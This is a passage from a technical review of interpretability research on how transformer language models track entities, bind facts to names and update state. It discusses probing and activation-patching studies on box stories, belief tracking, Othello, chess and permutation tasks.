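Kim and Schuster object that this may show only that the word "drain" leaves a trace on the description of the beaker it applies to. A better test would use instructions that don't give away the result. For instance, if someone pours one unit out of a beaker that holds three, the description would have to encode "two", a number that appears in neither sentence.

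No result from that test could apply to a left-to-right model, because the causal mask stops information from flowing back to earlier tokens. The conclusion that an opening description reflects later events and the backward flow to "has" both depend on the architecture.

Some of the findings can still hold in a left-to-right model. Such a model can keep a stated fact, in a form a linear probe can read, at the words that state it or at later ones. It can also keep information about a beaker near the words for that beaker, if the text has already supplied that information. The advantage of the last mention should be larger, because a mention that comes before an event contains no information about that event.

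Word order also affects whether the vector at an entity's name can hold its current state. In "You close the chest", the verb comes first, so the vector at "chest" could hold the new state. The move sentence in the box story names the apple before its destination, so no vector at the apple's name can hold its current location unless the story mentions the apple again.

Trained models do not necessarily use this opportunity. In CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues could not decode the updated contents of the affected boxes from the operation phrases, although a removal does leave a signal at the object's name.

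### Fixed facts gather at the end of a name

For facts that don't change, there is good evidence that names matter in left-to-right models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The base run is the same sentence with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. The researchers then restored one vector at a time from the normal run.

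If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle" in the normal run, $P_*$ its probability in the noisy run, and $P_*^{i,l}$ its probability after restoring the vector at position $i$ and layer $l$, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{effect of one vector} = P_*^{i,l} - P_*$$

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the sentence also had large effects in the last layers, which is expected because the model predicts from there, but the effect at the name was a new finding.

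The causal mask helps explain why the last token of the name matters. The tokenizer splits the name into "Space", "Need" and "le", and the model has the whole name only at "le". Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately, instead of restoring whole vectors. At the last token of the name, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They proposed that the feed-forward layers recognise the name and add facts memorised in training, and that attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the sentence.

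*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, another left-to-right model. Attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the last token of the name, probably because it was combining the name's tokens. However, the traces locate the token more precisely than the layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that in practice researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in one example.

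A Google DeepMind team reached a similar view in a series of posts on factual recall, which mainly examined Pythia-2.8B. They call the vector at the end of a name a "multi-token embedding". In "Michael Jordan", the early layers build a vector for the person at "Jordan", and a linear probe can read attributes such as his sport from it.

### Does the last token hold the whole entity?

Two studies from 2025 looked at the vectors for the entities themselves. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski tested how much of a name can be recovered from the vector at its last token. They took this vector from a news sentence, fed it back into the same model as if it were an input token, and added a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name.

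The best of the Pythia and Phi models tested rebuilt 65% of names exactly. The same procedure recovered only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the models treat names differently from arbitrary text. Success depended mainly on how often the name appears in training data, and less on its length. Phi-2 reached 93% when it could also copy from the original sentence. So for rarer names, the last token seems to identify which earlier words to copy without containing all of them.

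Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to reconstruct but made facts about the entity harder to recover. Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn a landmark's vector into its country's vector. The map produced the right country 74% of the time from the last token's vector and did worse from the average. The spelling of a name is therefore spread over its tokens, while facts about the entity are easier to recover from the last one.

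*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors for different mentions of the same entity in five left-to-right models. The vectors tended to cluster by entity, even though one entity can have several names and one name can refer to several entities. Scores for this clustering, similar to precision and recall, ranged from 0.66 to 0.9. Much of the information about identity lay in a small set of directions in the early layers.

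### Why fixed facts are poor evidence about changing ones

A model adds Seattle to the vector at the end of "Space Needle", but this doesn't show that it also adds the apple's current box to the vector at "apple". The location of the Space Needle is in the model's weights, so the model can look it up at every mention without passing anything from one mention to the next. The apple's box is given only in the story, so to have it at a new mention of "apple", the model must first link the apple to its box and then bring the result forward through attention.

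The early layers, where the model recognises names, also seem poorly suited to storing an entity's state. Google DeepMind tested how much of the preceding text these layers use by cutting a passage down to its last few tokens and comparing the vectors at the final token with those from the full passage. Even with only five tokens left, the vectors were much more alike in the early layers than in later ones. They were especially similar for tokens made of letters, apart from very common words. Adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" barely changed the vector at the name.

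Vectors in later layers depended more on distant text, though some information from further back arrived even in the early layers. In the later layers, a name could therefore pick up an event from many sentences earlier. The experiments on factual recall don't show that this happens, because their sentences don't describe anything changing.

The clusters that Sakata and colleagues found also don't show whether the model stores an entity's state at its name. The apple's identity doesn't change with the move, so its mentions should cluster whether or not the model records where it is. A probe for stable features of a name is likely to detect identity and miss state.

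One example from Morand and colleagues comes closer. They fed Phi-2 the words "The City of Lights iconic landmark", and the vector at "landmark" produced "Eiffel Tower". "Landmark" alone doesn't identify the Eiffel Tower, so the model must have used the earlier words. This shows that a noun's vector can hold something worked out from context. But the answer still depends on a fact learned in training, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and no event in the text changes it.

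A direct test would be to mention the object again after its location changes, in a sentence that doesn't give its location. The researcher could add "The apple is ripe" to the end of each of the two box stories that differ only in having every 0 and 1 swapped, then ask where the apple is. A probe could check whether the apple's current box can be read from the vectors at this last "apple". Swapping those vectors between the two stories would show whether the model uses them when it answers.

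## How does a model find the right mention when it needs a fact?

If nothing in the box story changes, the answer to a question is already in the text. After "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1", the model has to complete "Box 1 contains the" with "peach" rather than "apple". The vector at "peach" can't contain the box number that follows it, so the model needs some other link between "peach" and "Box 1", which researchers call binding.

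### Matching identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models mark the two words as belonging together. In their main task, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. On their account, the vector at each word is a sum of two parts:

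$$z_{\text{Bob}} = f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(2), \qquad z_{\text{Thailand}} = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(2)$$

The first part encodes the word, and the second is a binding identifier that marks the word as a member of the second pair. The two identifiers $b_E(2)$ and $b_A(2)$ needn't be equal, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose identifier matches his, so the vector at "Bob" doesn't have to contain Thailand.

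If this is right, swapping the identifiers should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't isolate the identifiers, so they estimated the difference between them. They subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the names. The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, scored against what the text says and corrected for the model's general preference for some answers.

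| Identifiers swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the best evidence that the model uses the identifiers. Making both edits restores the right answers. If the edits merely damaged the vectors, making both should do more harm than making one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

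The identifier for a country was at the country's token. For a name, it was at both the name and the next token, so the experiments changed both. The method also worked when a name and its country didn't have a clause to themselves, as in "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Identifiers carried over between tasks. With three people, where guessing is right a third of the time, identifiers estimated from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, and those estimated from sentences about favourite foods gave 0.80.

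There is at least one exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned model, two labelled options, "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then replaced the vectors at the end of each option with those from a text with the labels reversed. Both texts had the same options in the same order, so the identifiers should have been the same, but the model's answers almost completely switched. In this format the label comes before the option, and the model had stored the label itself at the option.

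### A circuit for the box task

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the path from question to answer in Llama-7B. They used seven boxes with letters for names and no operations, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". By patching the connections between attention heads, they identified 72 heads that work at three tokens:

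1. At the first "F", five heads attend to the clause that ends there.
2. At the "F" in the question, 20 heads draw on the first "F" and pick up the position of the answer in the list.
3. At the final "the", seven heads copy this position from the "F" in the question.
4. Also at "the", mostly in later layers, 40 heads use the position to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

Evidence that steps 2 and 3 pass on a position comes from a patching experiment with two texts. In the base text, Boxes X, Y and Z hold a document, a pot and a cross, and the question is about Box X. In the source text, Boxes A, B and C hold a book, a cup and a computer, and the question is about Box C. Patching heads from the source text into the base text should make the model output "computer" if those heads carry the answer itself, or "cross", the third object in the base text, if they carry a position. A search for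 heads with each effect identified 14 of the 20 heads in step 2 and five of the seven in step 3 as carrying a position, and all 40 in step 4 as carrying the answer. The five heads in step 1 showed none of the effects tested, so their role is a guess based on where they attend.

When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the 72-head circuit with its average, the model still answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as when it was intact. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, accuracy was zero. The full model still got 19% right without the 40 heads of step 4, so other heads can partly compensate for them. Accuracy was 4% without the heads of step 2 and 58% without those of step 1.

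Step 4 matters most for where state sits. The model fetches the word from "apple" itself, even though both "F"s come later and it could have stored the word at either of them and copied it from there. Tang and colleagues found the same four groups in CodeLlama-13B. They also found a similar circuit, with partly different heads, for objects that a later sentence adds.

Feng and Steinhardt's experiment doesn't rule out that models use order to find the right mention. They changed the position signal that attention receives so that the two names appeared to have traded places. The answers hardly changed, which suggested that position doesn't matter. But they made this change after the model had computed the vectors, which could already contain something like "second in the list". Their identifiers may well encode order, because they are averages over second pairs.

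A newer paper, *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), supports this reading. Zhou gave models four facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and measured how the vector at the last token of the prompt changes when the question switches from one fact to another. Zhou then averaged this change over many texts and added it to the vector in a new text with different names and contents. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the success rates fell to 45%, 42% and 14%. The vector also seems to encode the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Questions about her produced vectors closer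 to the pattern for "second" than for "third" in at least 96% of cases.

### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general pattern behind these results. The model makes two copies of one piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later token that needs the payload. An attention head at the later token computes a query vector $q$ from the pointer and a key vector $k$ from each earlier token, and weights each token in proportion to

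$$\exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. A matching address gives a large product, so the head attends to that token and copies its payload.

Their main experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct and short stories about two people who can't see what the other is doing. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. On the proposed account, each person, container and drink gets an ordering identifier, "first" or "second" of its kind, and the model answers with two lookbacks:

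- **Binding lookback.** The vector at "coffee" holds copies of the identifiers for Carla and the cup as its address, and "second drink" as its payload. The question brings the same two identifiers to the final token, where they act as a pointer and retrieve "second drink".
- **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the identifier at "coffee" and retrieves the word.

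In the source story for the final-token patching experiment, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. Copying the final token's vector from this story into the original at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story. This is what the model should output if the copied vector holds "first drink" but not the word "tea". After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" in all 80 test pairs.

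Prakash and colleagues tested the addresses using a version of the story with its two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the reversed story. This changed only the words' order information, but the answer flipped, most reliably at layers 33 to 38. Changing the vectors at the people and containers also flipped it, at layers 20 to 34, but only if the drinks' vectors stayed fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, so the answer didn't flip.

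A mismatch between the two copies can also hide information from a patching experiment. Some stories add a sentence about whether one person can see the other. The model should use what she saw if she can, and otherwise answer "unknown". Patching this sentence from a "can see" story into a "cannot see" story worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. At layers 24 to 31, neither patch worked alone but both together did, so a search that patched one place at a time would have missed the information there.

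Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results, as did BigToM, a more varied set of stories, in the experiments that its looser structure allowed. The layers matched, but the pointer lay along different directions in the activations, so a probe trained on one kind of story may work poorly on another. The main experiments also covered only two people at a time and only stories whose questions the model answered correctly.

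### Longer lists need more than position

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that retrieving a word by its clause's position works well in short lists but becomes unreliable in long ones. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 clauses. They found evidence for three retrieval mechanisms. The positional mechanism finds a clause by its place in the list. The lexical mechanism finds the clause by a word it contains. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer word and leads back to it.

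The researchers designed their patching experiment so that each route gives a different answer. The base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the last token's vector from the source into the base, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

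| What the copied vector holds | Answer in the base text |
|---|---|
| Position: "second clause" | jam |
| Queried word: "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer to the answer: "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

Position almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2B's answers at the start and end of a 20-clause list, but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. Many other answers came from clauses near the right position, so the model seems to encode the position only approximately. Lexical and reflexive retrieval compensate for this, and the word order within the clause determines which one dominates. If the answer comes last, its vector can contain the words before it, and the model can match on those. If the clause is "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer comes before "tea", so its vector can't contain "tea". The model instead stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea",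 retrieves it when "tea" appears in the question, and follows it back to "Tim".

In the reflexive result, the patch may have carried over the answer itself, because "pie" is also the answer to the source text. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to "cod", a word that isn't in the base text. Patching at the same layer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did. The vector at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer to the answer, and that pointer had no target in the base text.

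They also traced the signals between tokens in Gemma-2-2B, using questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?" Blocking attention from the last token to "medicine" and the token after it, in layers 11 to 16, cut accuracy from 98% to 8%. When the answer came second in its clause, blocking "medicine" from attending to all the objects and boxes in the list still left accuracy at 90%, since the word itself is the lexical signal. When the answer came first, blocking the queried word from attending to its own earlier mention and the next token cut accuracy to 6%, because the queried word has to get the reflexive pointer from there.

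To see how the signals combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the candidate answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$ that is wider when $i_P$ is near the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single clause. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95 on average. Exact position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50). Dropping the lexical term barely changed the score when the answer came first in its clause, but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75 when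 the answer came last.

These scores come from patched runs in which the researchers made the three signals conflict. In ordinary text the signals select the same clause, and when the researchers made two of them agree, the model consistently gave the answer those two shared. So position alone poorly explains how models retrieve facts from long lists, but that doesn't mean models usually retrieve the wrong ones. Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler text weakened the lexical signal and nearly eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

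The balance between the routes also depends on the model's design. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of test on 22 open models with lists of 20 items. Thirteen of the models use rotary position encoding, which is a common way to give attention information about token order. These models use the same form of the encoding in every layer, and in all 13, position was the most common single route. The other nine, including Gemma-3 and Gemma-4, vary the encoding between layers, and in all of them the lexical or reflexive route was the most common. Position accounted for 65% of the classified answers in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma-4.

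To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that differ only in attention and position encoding. In the model with the uniform design, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.30. Restricting half of the layers to nearby text didn't lower the ratio (0.40), but it fell to 0.14 when they also removed the position encoding from the layers that attend to the whole text. The earlier circuit and lookback studies used models with the uniform design, so they may overstate the role of position in newer models. However, Zhou's order-of-mention vectors worked better in Gemma-3-4B than in Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama has the uniform design, perhaps because his lists had only four facts.

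### A pointer in one place, the content in another

Together, these results give a rough picture of what each token contributes when a model with a strong positional route completes "Box 1 contains the".

| Token | What the model uses from it |
|---|---|
| "peach" in the description | The word "peach" and its place in the list |
| "1" after it | A link between Box 1 and that place |
| "1" in the question | The place of the answer in the list |
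| Final "the", middle layers | The same place, as a pointer |
| Final "the", late layers | The word "peach" |

A probe for the contents of Box 1 would succeed at the final "the" in late layers but could fail there in the middle layers. Patching that token at either depth could change the answer, and so could patching the "1" in the question. The two methods would then give different locations for the same fact, but the results would be consistent because the probe detects the content, while a patch can also change the pointer.

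A patch can reveal the pointer only if the answer's position in the list differs between the two stories. If the source story puts a lamp in Box 0 and a cup in Box 1, the answer is still second, so copying the pointer changes nothing, and the researcher may conclude that the model doesn't use that vector. If the source story mentions Box 1 first, the same patch should change the answer to "apple". A researcher who checks only whether the model gives the source's answer will still miss this effect. In the story about the drinks, someone who counted only "tea" as a success would have concluded that the final token held nothing useful before about layer 52.

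The pointer can also move between tokens before the model follows it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that takes both images and text, in a task about letters inside shapes. The paper reports that attention heads in layers 15 to 21 compute the pointer at the word for the shape. It also reports that the model follows the pointer later, at a colon, whose vector carries it in layers 23 to 29.

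Probing an entity's own token for content can give weak results for the same reason. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave two entities different colours and tried to read both sets of colours at one entity's token. The probe read that entity's own colours better than the other's by only 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and the advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model rereads the colour from its source when a question requires it, instead of keeping it at the entity's token.

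A pointer such as "first drink" doesn't specify a fact on its own, because it means beer in one story and tea in another. Anyone who reads it from the activations also has to find the word it points to. Propositional probes, which are meant to recover whole statements, handle this by reading words at separate tokens and comparing their binding identifiers.

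## When do verbs and move tokens hold an up-to-date state?

A model can find the apple by looking up where the text put it, as long as nothing has moved it since. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) distinguishes this kind of lookup, at which attention is highly effective, from maintaining a state that each new event changes. The best evidence that transformers can maintain such a state comes from models trained only on board games or puzzles, where almost every token is part of an event.

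### Othello: a board at every move

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between it and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games to predict legal next moves. Its only input was the list of moves, with one token for each square. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

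Because discs flip, working out the current board requires following the whole game. The researchers trained probes on the model's vector at the latest move to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% for an untrained model. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained model.

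A probe with a hidden layer might have worked out part of the board itself, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe is enough when discs are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's. Accuracy was 99.6% with these labels, compared with 75% when discs were labelled black or white. Always choosing the most common colour for a square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

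The model also uses this board. Li and colleagues edited the vector at the last move until the probe read a different colour on one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit had to be repeated in several successive layers, because otherwise the next layer could restore the old disc from the unedited vectors at earlier moves. The model therefore acts on the board held at the last move token, but the earlier tokens contain enough information to rebuild it.

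*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows that a model doesn't always use a board state that a probe can read. In a one-layer Othello model, a linear probe could read the board about as well as in the first layer of larger models, but editing the represented board did not change the predicted moves to match. The same kind of edit did change them to match in a model with four layers and one attention head per layer.

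The model works out the board after every move from the earlier moves, rather than by revising the previous board one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that revising it this way would take about 60 layers for a full game. Attention heads in the first layer copy earlier moves to the current token, and these moves identify the occupied squares. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The vector encodes both the resulting board and which discs the latest move flipped.

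The decoded board is slightly less reliable for recent changes. Li and colleagues found that moderate-sized probes were most accurate for squares that had been in their current state for some time, and less accurate for squares that had just changed or had been unchanged for a very long time.

### Chess: the character before the next move

In Othello, the model has to predict the next move immediately after each move token. Each move token is therefore also a query position, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the model holds the board state there because the token records a move or because the model must predict the next one. Chess notation separates these roles slightly, because it spreads a move over several characters. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on 16 million human games in the form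 "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with one token per character. At "N" the model can tell that a knight will move, but the knight's destination isn't settled until "3".

Karvonen probed the model at the full stop before each White move and the space before each Black move, not at the characters of the move itself, according to an earlier write-up, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024). At these positions, a linear probe on the larger model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained model.

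To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the text unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the model kept moving it. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit also made the probe's readings for other pawns less distinct.

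In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) did train probes on the tokens of the move, using the last five tokens of each game to cover every stage. Edits based on these probes succeeded 88% of the time, but because the researchers pooled the stages, this doesn't show at which token the new board first appears. They also report that the model's activations for a board don't depend on the moves that led to it, as one would expect if the activations hold a state and not just a record of the game.

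Part of what looks like a computed state can also come from a symbol in the text. Chess notation marks a move that gives check with "+". Kutasov and Steinberg, in a five-day project on an eight-layer chess model by Karvonen, studied 30 internal features that become active at the full stop when White is in check. When they deleted the "+" from the text, these features almost never became active, even though the model could predict a missing "+" about 97% of the time. The features apparently depended on the written symbol. The share of legal moves fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, still more than Kutasov and Steinberg would expect if the model had lost all information about the check.

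### Combining moves before applying them

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how a model combines a long series of changes. Each token in their task is a permutation, a rearrangement of three or five objects, and the model has to output the current order after every token. They mainly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on sequences of 100 permutations. They compared four methods a transformer might use, each of which would produce a different pattern of important positions.

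| Method | What token $t$ holds after layer $l$ | Tokens the final answer still depends on | Layers for 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The current order if $t \le l$, otherwise its own move | Token $l$ and all later ones | 100 |
| Parallel | The current order, after a fixed number of layers | All at first, then only the last | A fixed number |
| Associative | The combined effect of the last $2^l$ moves | Every $2^l$-th token, counting back from the last | 7 |
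| Parity-associative | Whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, from an early layer, and the rest as in the associative method | As in the associative method, except that parity reaches the last token early | About 7 |

The associative method works because two moves can be combined into one before the model knows what order they apply to. If $a_t$ is the move at token $t$ and $h_t^l$ the combined move stored there after layer $l$, then

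$$h_t^l = h_{t-2^{l-1}}^{l-1} \cdot h_t^{l-1} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t$$

where the product applies the left-hand moves first, and moves before the start of the sequence count as no change.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and the text contains four swaps. "Shift left" moves each object one place to the left, except the leftmost, which goes to the right end. "Shift right" does the reverse.

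| Token | Its own move | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Current order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap left and middle | Move 1: swap left and middle | Same | BAC |
| 2 | Swap middle and right | Moves 1–2: shift left | Same | BCA |
| 3 | Swap left and middle | Moves 2–3: shift right | Moves 1–3: swap left and right | CBA |
| 4 | Swap middle and right | Moves 3–4: shift left | Moves 1–4: shift right | CAB |

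After the first layer, token 4 holds the effect of only the last two moves, which would turn ABC into BCA, the wrong order. In the second layer, the model adds the effect of the first two moves from token 2. Each pair of moves is a left shift, and two left shifts equal one right shift, so the result is CAB.

The answer at token 4 depends on the activations at all four tokens before the first layer, at tokens 2 and 4 after the first layer, and at token 4 alone after the second. Token 3 ends up with the correct order for its own point in the sequence, but token 4 never uses it. A probe could therefore read an up-to-date state at token 3, even though editing that state would not change the final answer.

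In the parity-associative method, the model first computes whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Four is even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. The model then combines moves as above to choose among them.

### What patching showed

To distinguish the methods, the researchers used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first move. They ran the altered sequence, restored the original vectors at one layer from the first token up to some later token, and checked whether the original answer returned. If a model uses the associative method in the four-swap example, restoring token 1 is enough before the first layer. After the first layer, restoring token 1 alone does nothing because the information has already moved to token 2, so the researchers have to restore both. The stretch of tokens they have to restore should therefore double with each layer.

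Some of the trained models showed this doubling, and others showed the pattern for the parity-associative method. None showed evidence of the sequential or the parallel method. Setting single tokens to zero gave consistent results. In early layers, zeroing almost any token did serious damage, while in deeper layers the tokens that mattered were further and further apart.

In parity-associative models, restoring the middle-layer activations of a long enough prefix recovered part of the answer but left its parity wrong, because the last token had already received the parity of the altered sequence. Some attention heads in these models attended mainly to moves with odd parity, and the researchers found no such heads in the associative models. With three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the right order a probability of one third, as expected if it could decode only the parity.

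The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative method if they had not, while GPT-2 models split about evenly. Li and colleagues caution that a model can match one of these patterns without using the exact algorithm, and that the results may not apply to situations described in natural language. Training also required the models to give the current order at every token, which directly favored computing it there.

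### When a move token holds only part of the state

The method a model uses affects what a probe finds late in a long sequence. As sequences got longer, parity-associative models lost the exact order before they lost the parity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found a more lasting form of this loss in small transformers trained from scratch, which followed the exact state only for the first few moves. With three objects, models that got the parity right then chose the correct order only a third of the time, no better than guessing among the three orders with that parity.

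In another puzzle, with twelve possible states, a four-layer model identified the correct group of four states 99.96% of the time between moves 17 and 100, but the exact state only 24.98% of the time. Linear probes on these models could identify the group but were near chance at picking the correct state within it. Shuffling the earlier moves hardly changed the predictions, so the later tokens seem to hold something closer to a tally of the moves than to their combined effect.

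Longer training helped only a little. In a four-object puzzle, a transformer still tracked the exact order for only the first nine moves after five million training updates. Depth may explain some of the difference from Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, because four layers can cover at most 16 moves by combining them in pairs. In such a model, a parity probe could succeed at every token even though an exact-order probe would fail at most of them.

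### When the model writes each state down

A model that writes out intermediate states needs much less depth, because it can start each step from the state it last wrote. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models to read a list of moves and then write the state after each one. In the four-swap example, the model would read the swaps and then write "BAC", "BCA", "CBA" and "CAB", each as a single token. Their main task used rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible states.

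Zhang and colleagues patched individual components and found two places that mattered at every step. One was the first feed-forward layer at the token for the current move (here, the fourth swap). The other was the late feed-forward layers at the last position (here, the written "CBA"). Attention heads carry the move to the last position, where the late layers combine it with the written state to produce the next state. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the move, a probe at the last position could almost never identify the move, which it normally did more than 90% of the time.

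The move token comes after all the earlier moves, so under the causal mask it could hold the current state. In these models, however, it supplies the move, and the model takes the previous state from what it has written. False states further back in the written list hardly affected accuracy, but when the most recent one was false, accuracy fell to 1.7%. If "CBA" were changed to "ABC" in the example, a model that applied the last swap to the written state would answer "ACB".

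Training on texts with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%. The retrained models seem to recover the correct state from the position just before the false state, where they had computed it to predict the next token. Blocking attention to that position in the last layer reduced a probe's accuracy for the next state from above 90% to nearly zero. The vector at that position can therefore hold the correct state even when the text after it states a wrong one.

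If the training texts left out some of the intermediate states, the last position also held states further ahead. A probe there could read the next state and the two after it, with the later states appearing in higher layers. But the method did not extend far beyond the training length. Models trained on up to 20 moves got 99% of sequences right at 20 moves but only 8.8% at 25.

### Why "Remove" differs from a game move

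Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Remove" in "Remove the jar from Box 2" can hold the state before the removal but not which object is removed. The model could first represent the new state at "jar", since the description has already said which box the jar is in.

An Othello token names the square where a disc is placed. The turn order gives the player and the previous board gives the flips, so the new board is fully determined as soon as the model reads the token. English spreads the same kind of information over a verb, an object and often a place. The "N" in the chess move "Nf3" is closer to an English verb, because it gives the kind of piece that moves but not where it goes.

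Move tokens and verbs also differ in what the model has to predict next. After an Othello move, the model needs the board state to predict a legal reply. The word after "Remove" is probably "the" whatever the boxes contain, so the model has little need to compute their contents to predict it. Training could still favour storing some of the state at the verb for later tokens to use, but the tokens at the end of the sentence have access to more information and could serve the same purpose.

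Word order doesn't prevent every verb from holding the new state. In "The jar broke" or "The chest opened", the subject comes first and the verb completes the event, so the vector at the verb could hold the new state. The same is true of many sentences in Japanese, where the verb normally comes last.

No published experiment seems to probe or patch the verb alone in a text where the state changes. The closest is the probe that Li, Nye and Andreas trained on "has" in the beaker descriptions, but "has" introduces a starting state, and their encoders could read later words. Tang and colleagues found the removal signal at the object word and the box number, which both come after the verb.

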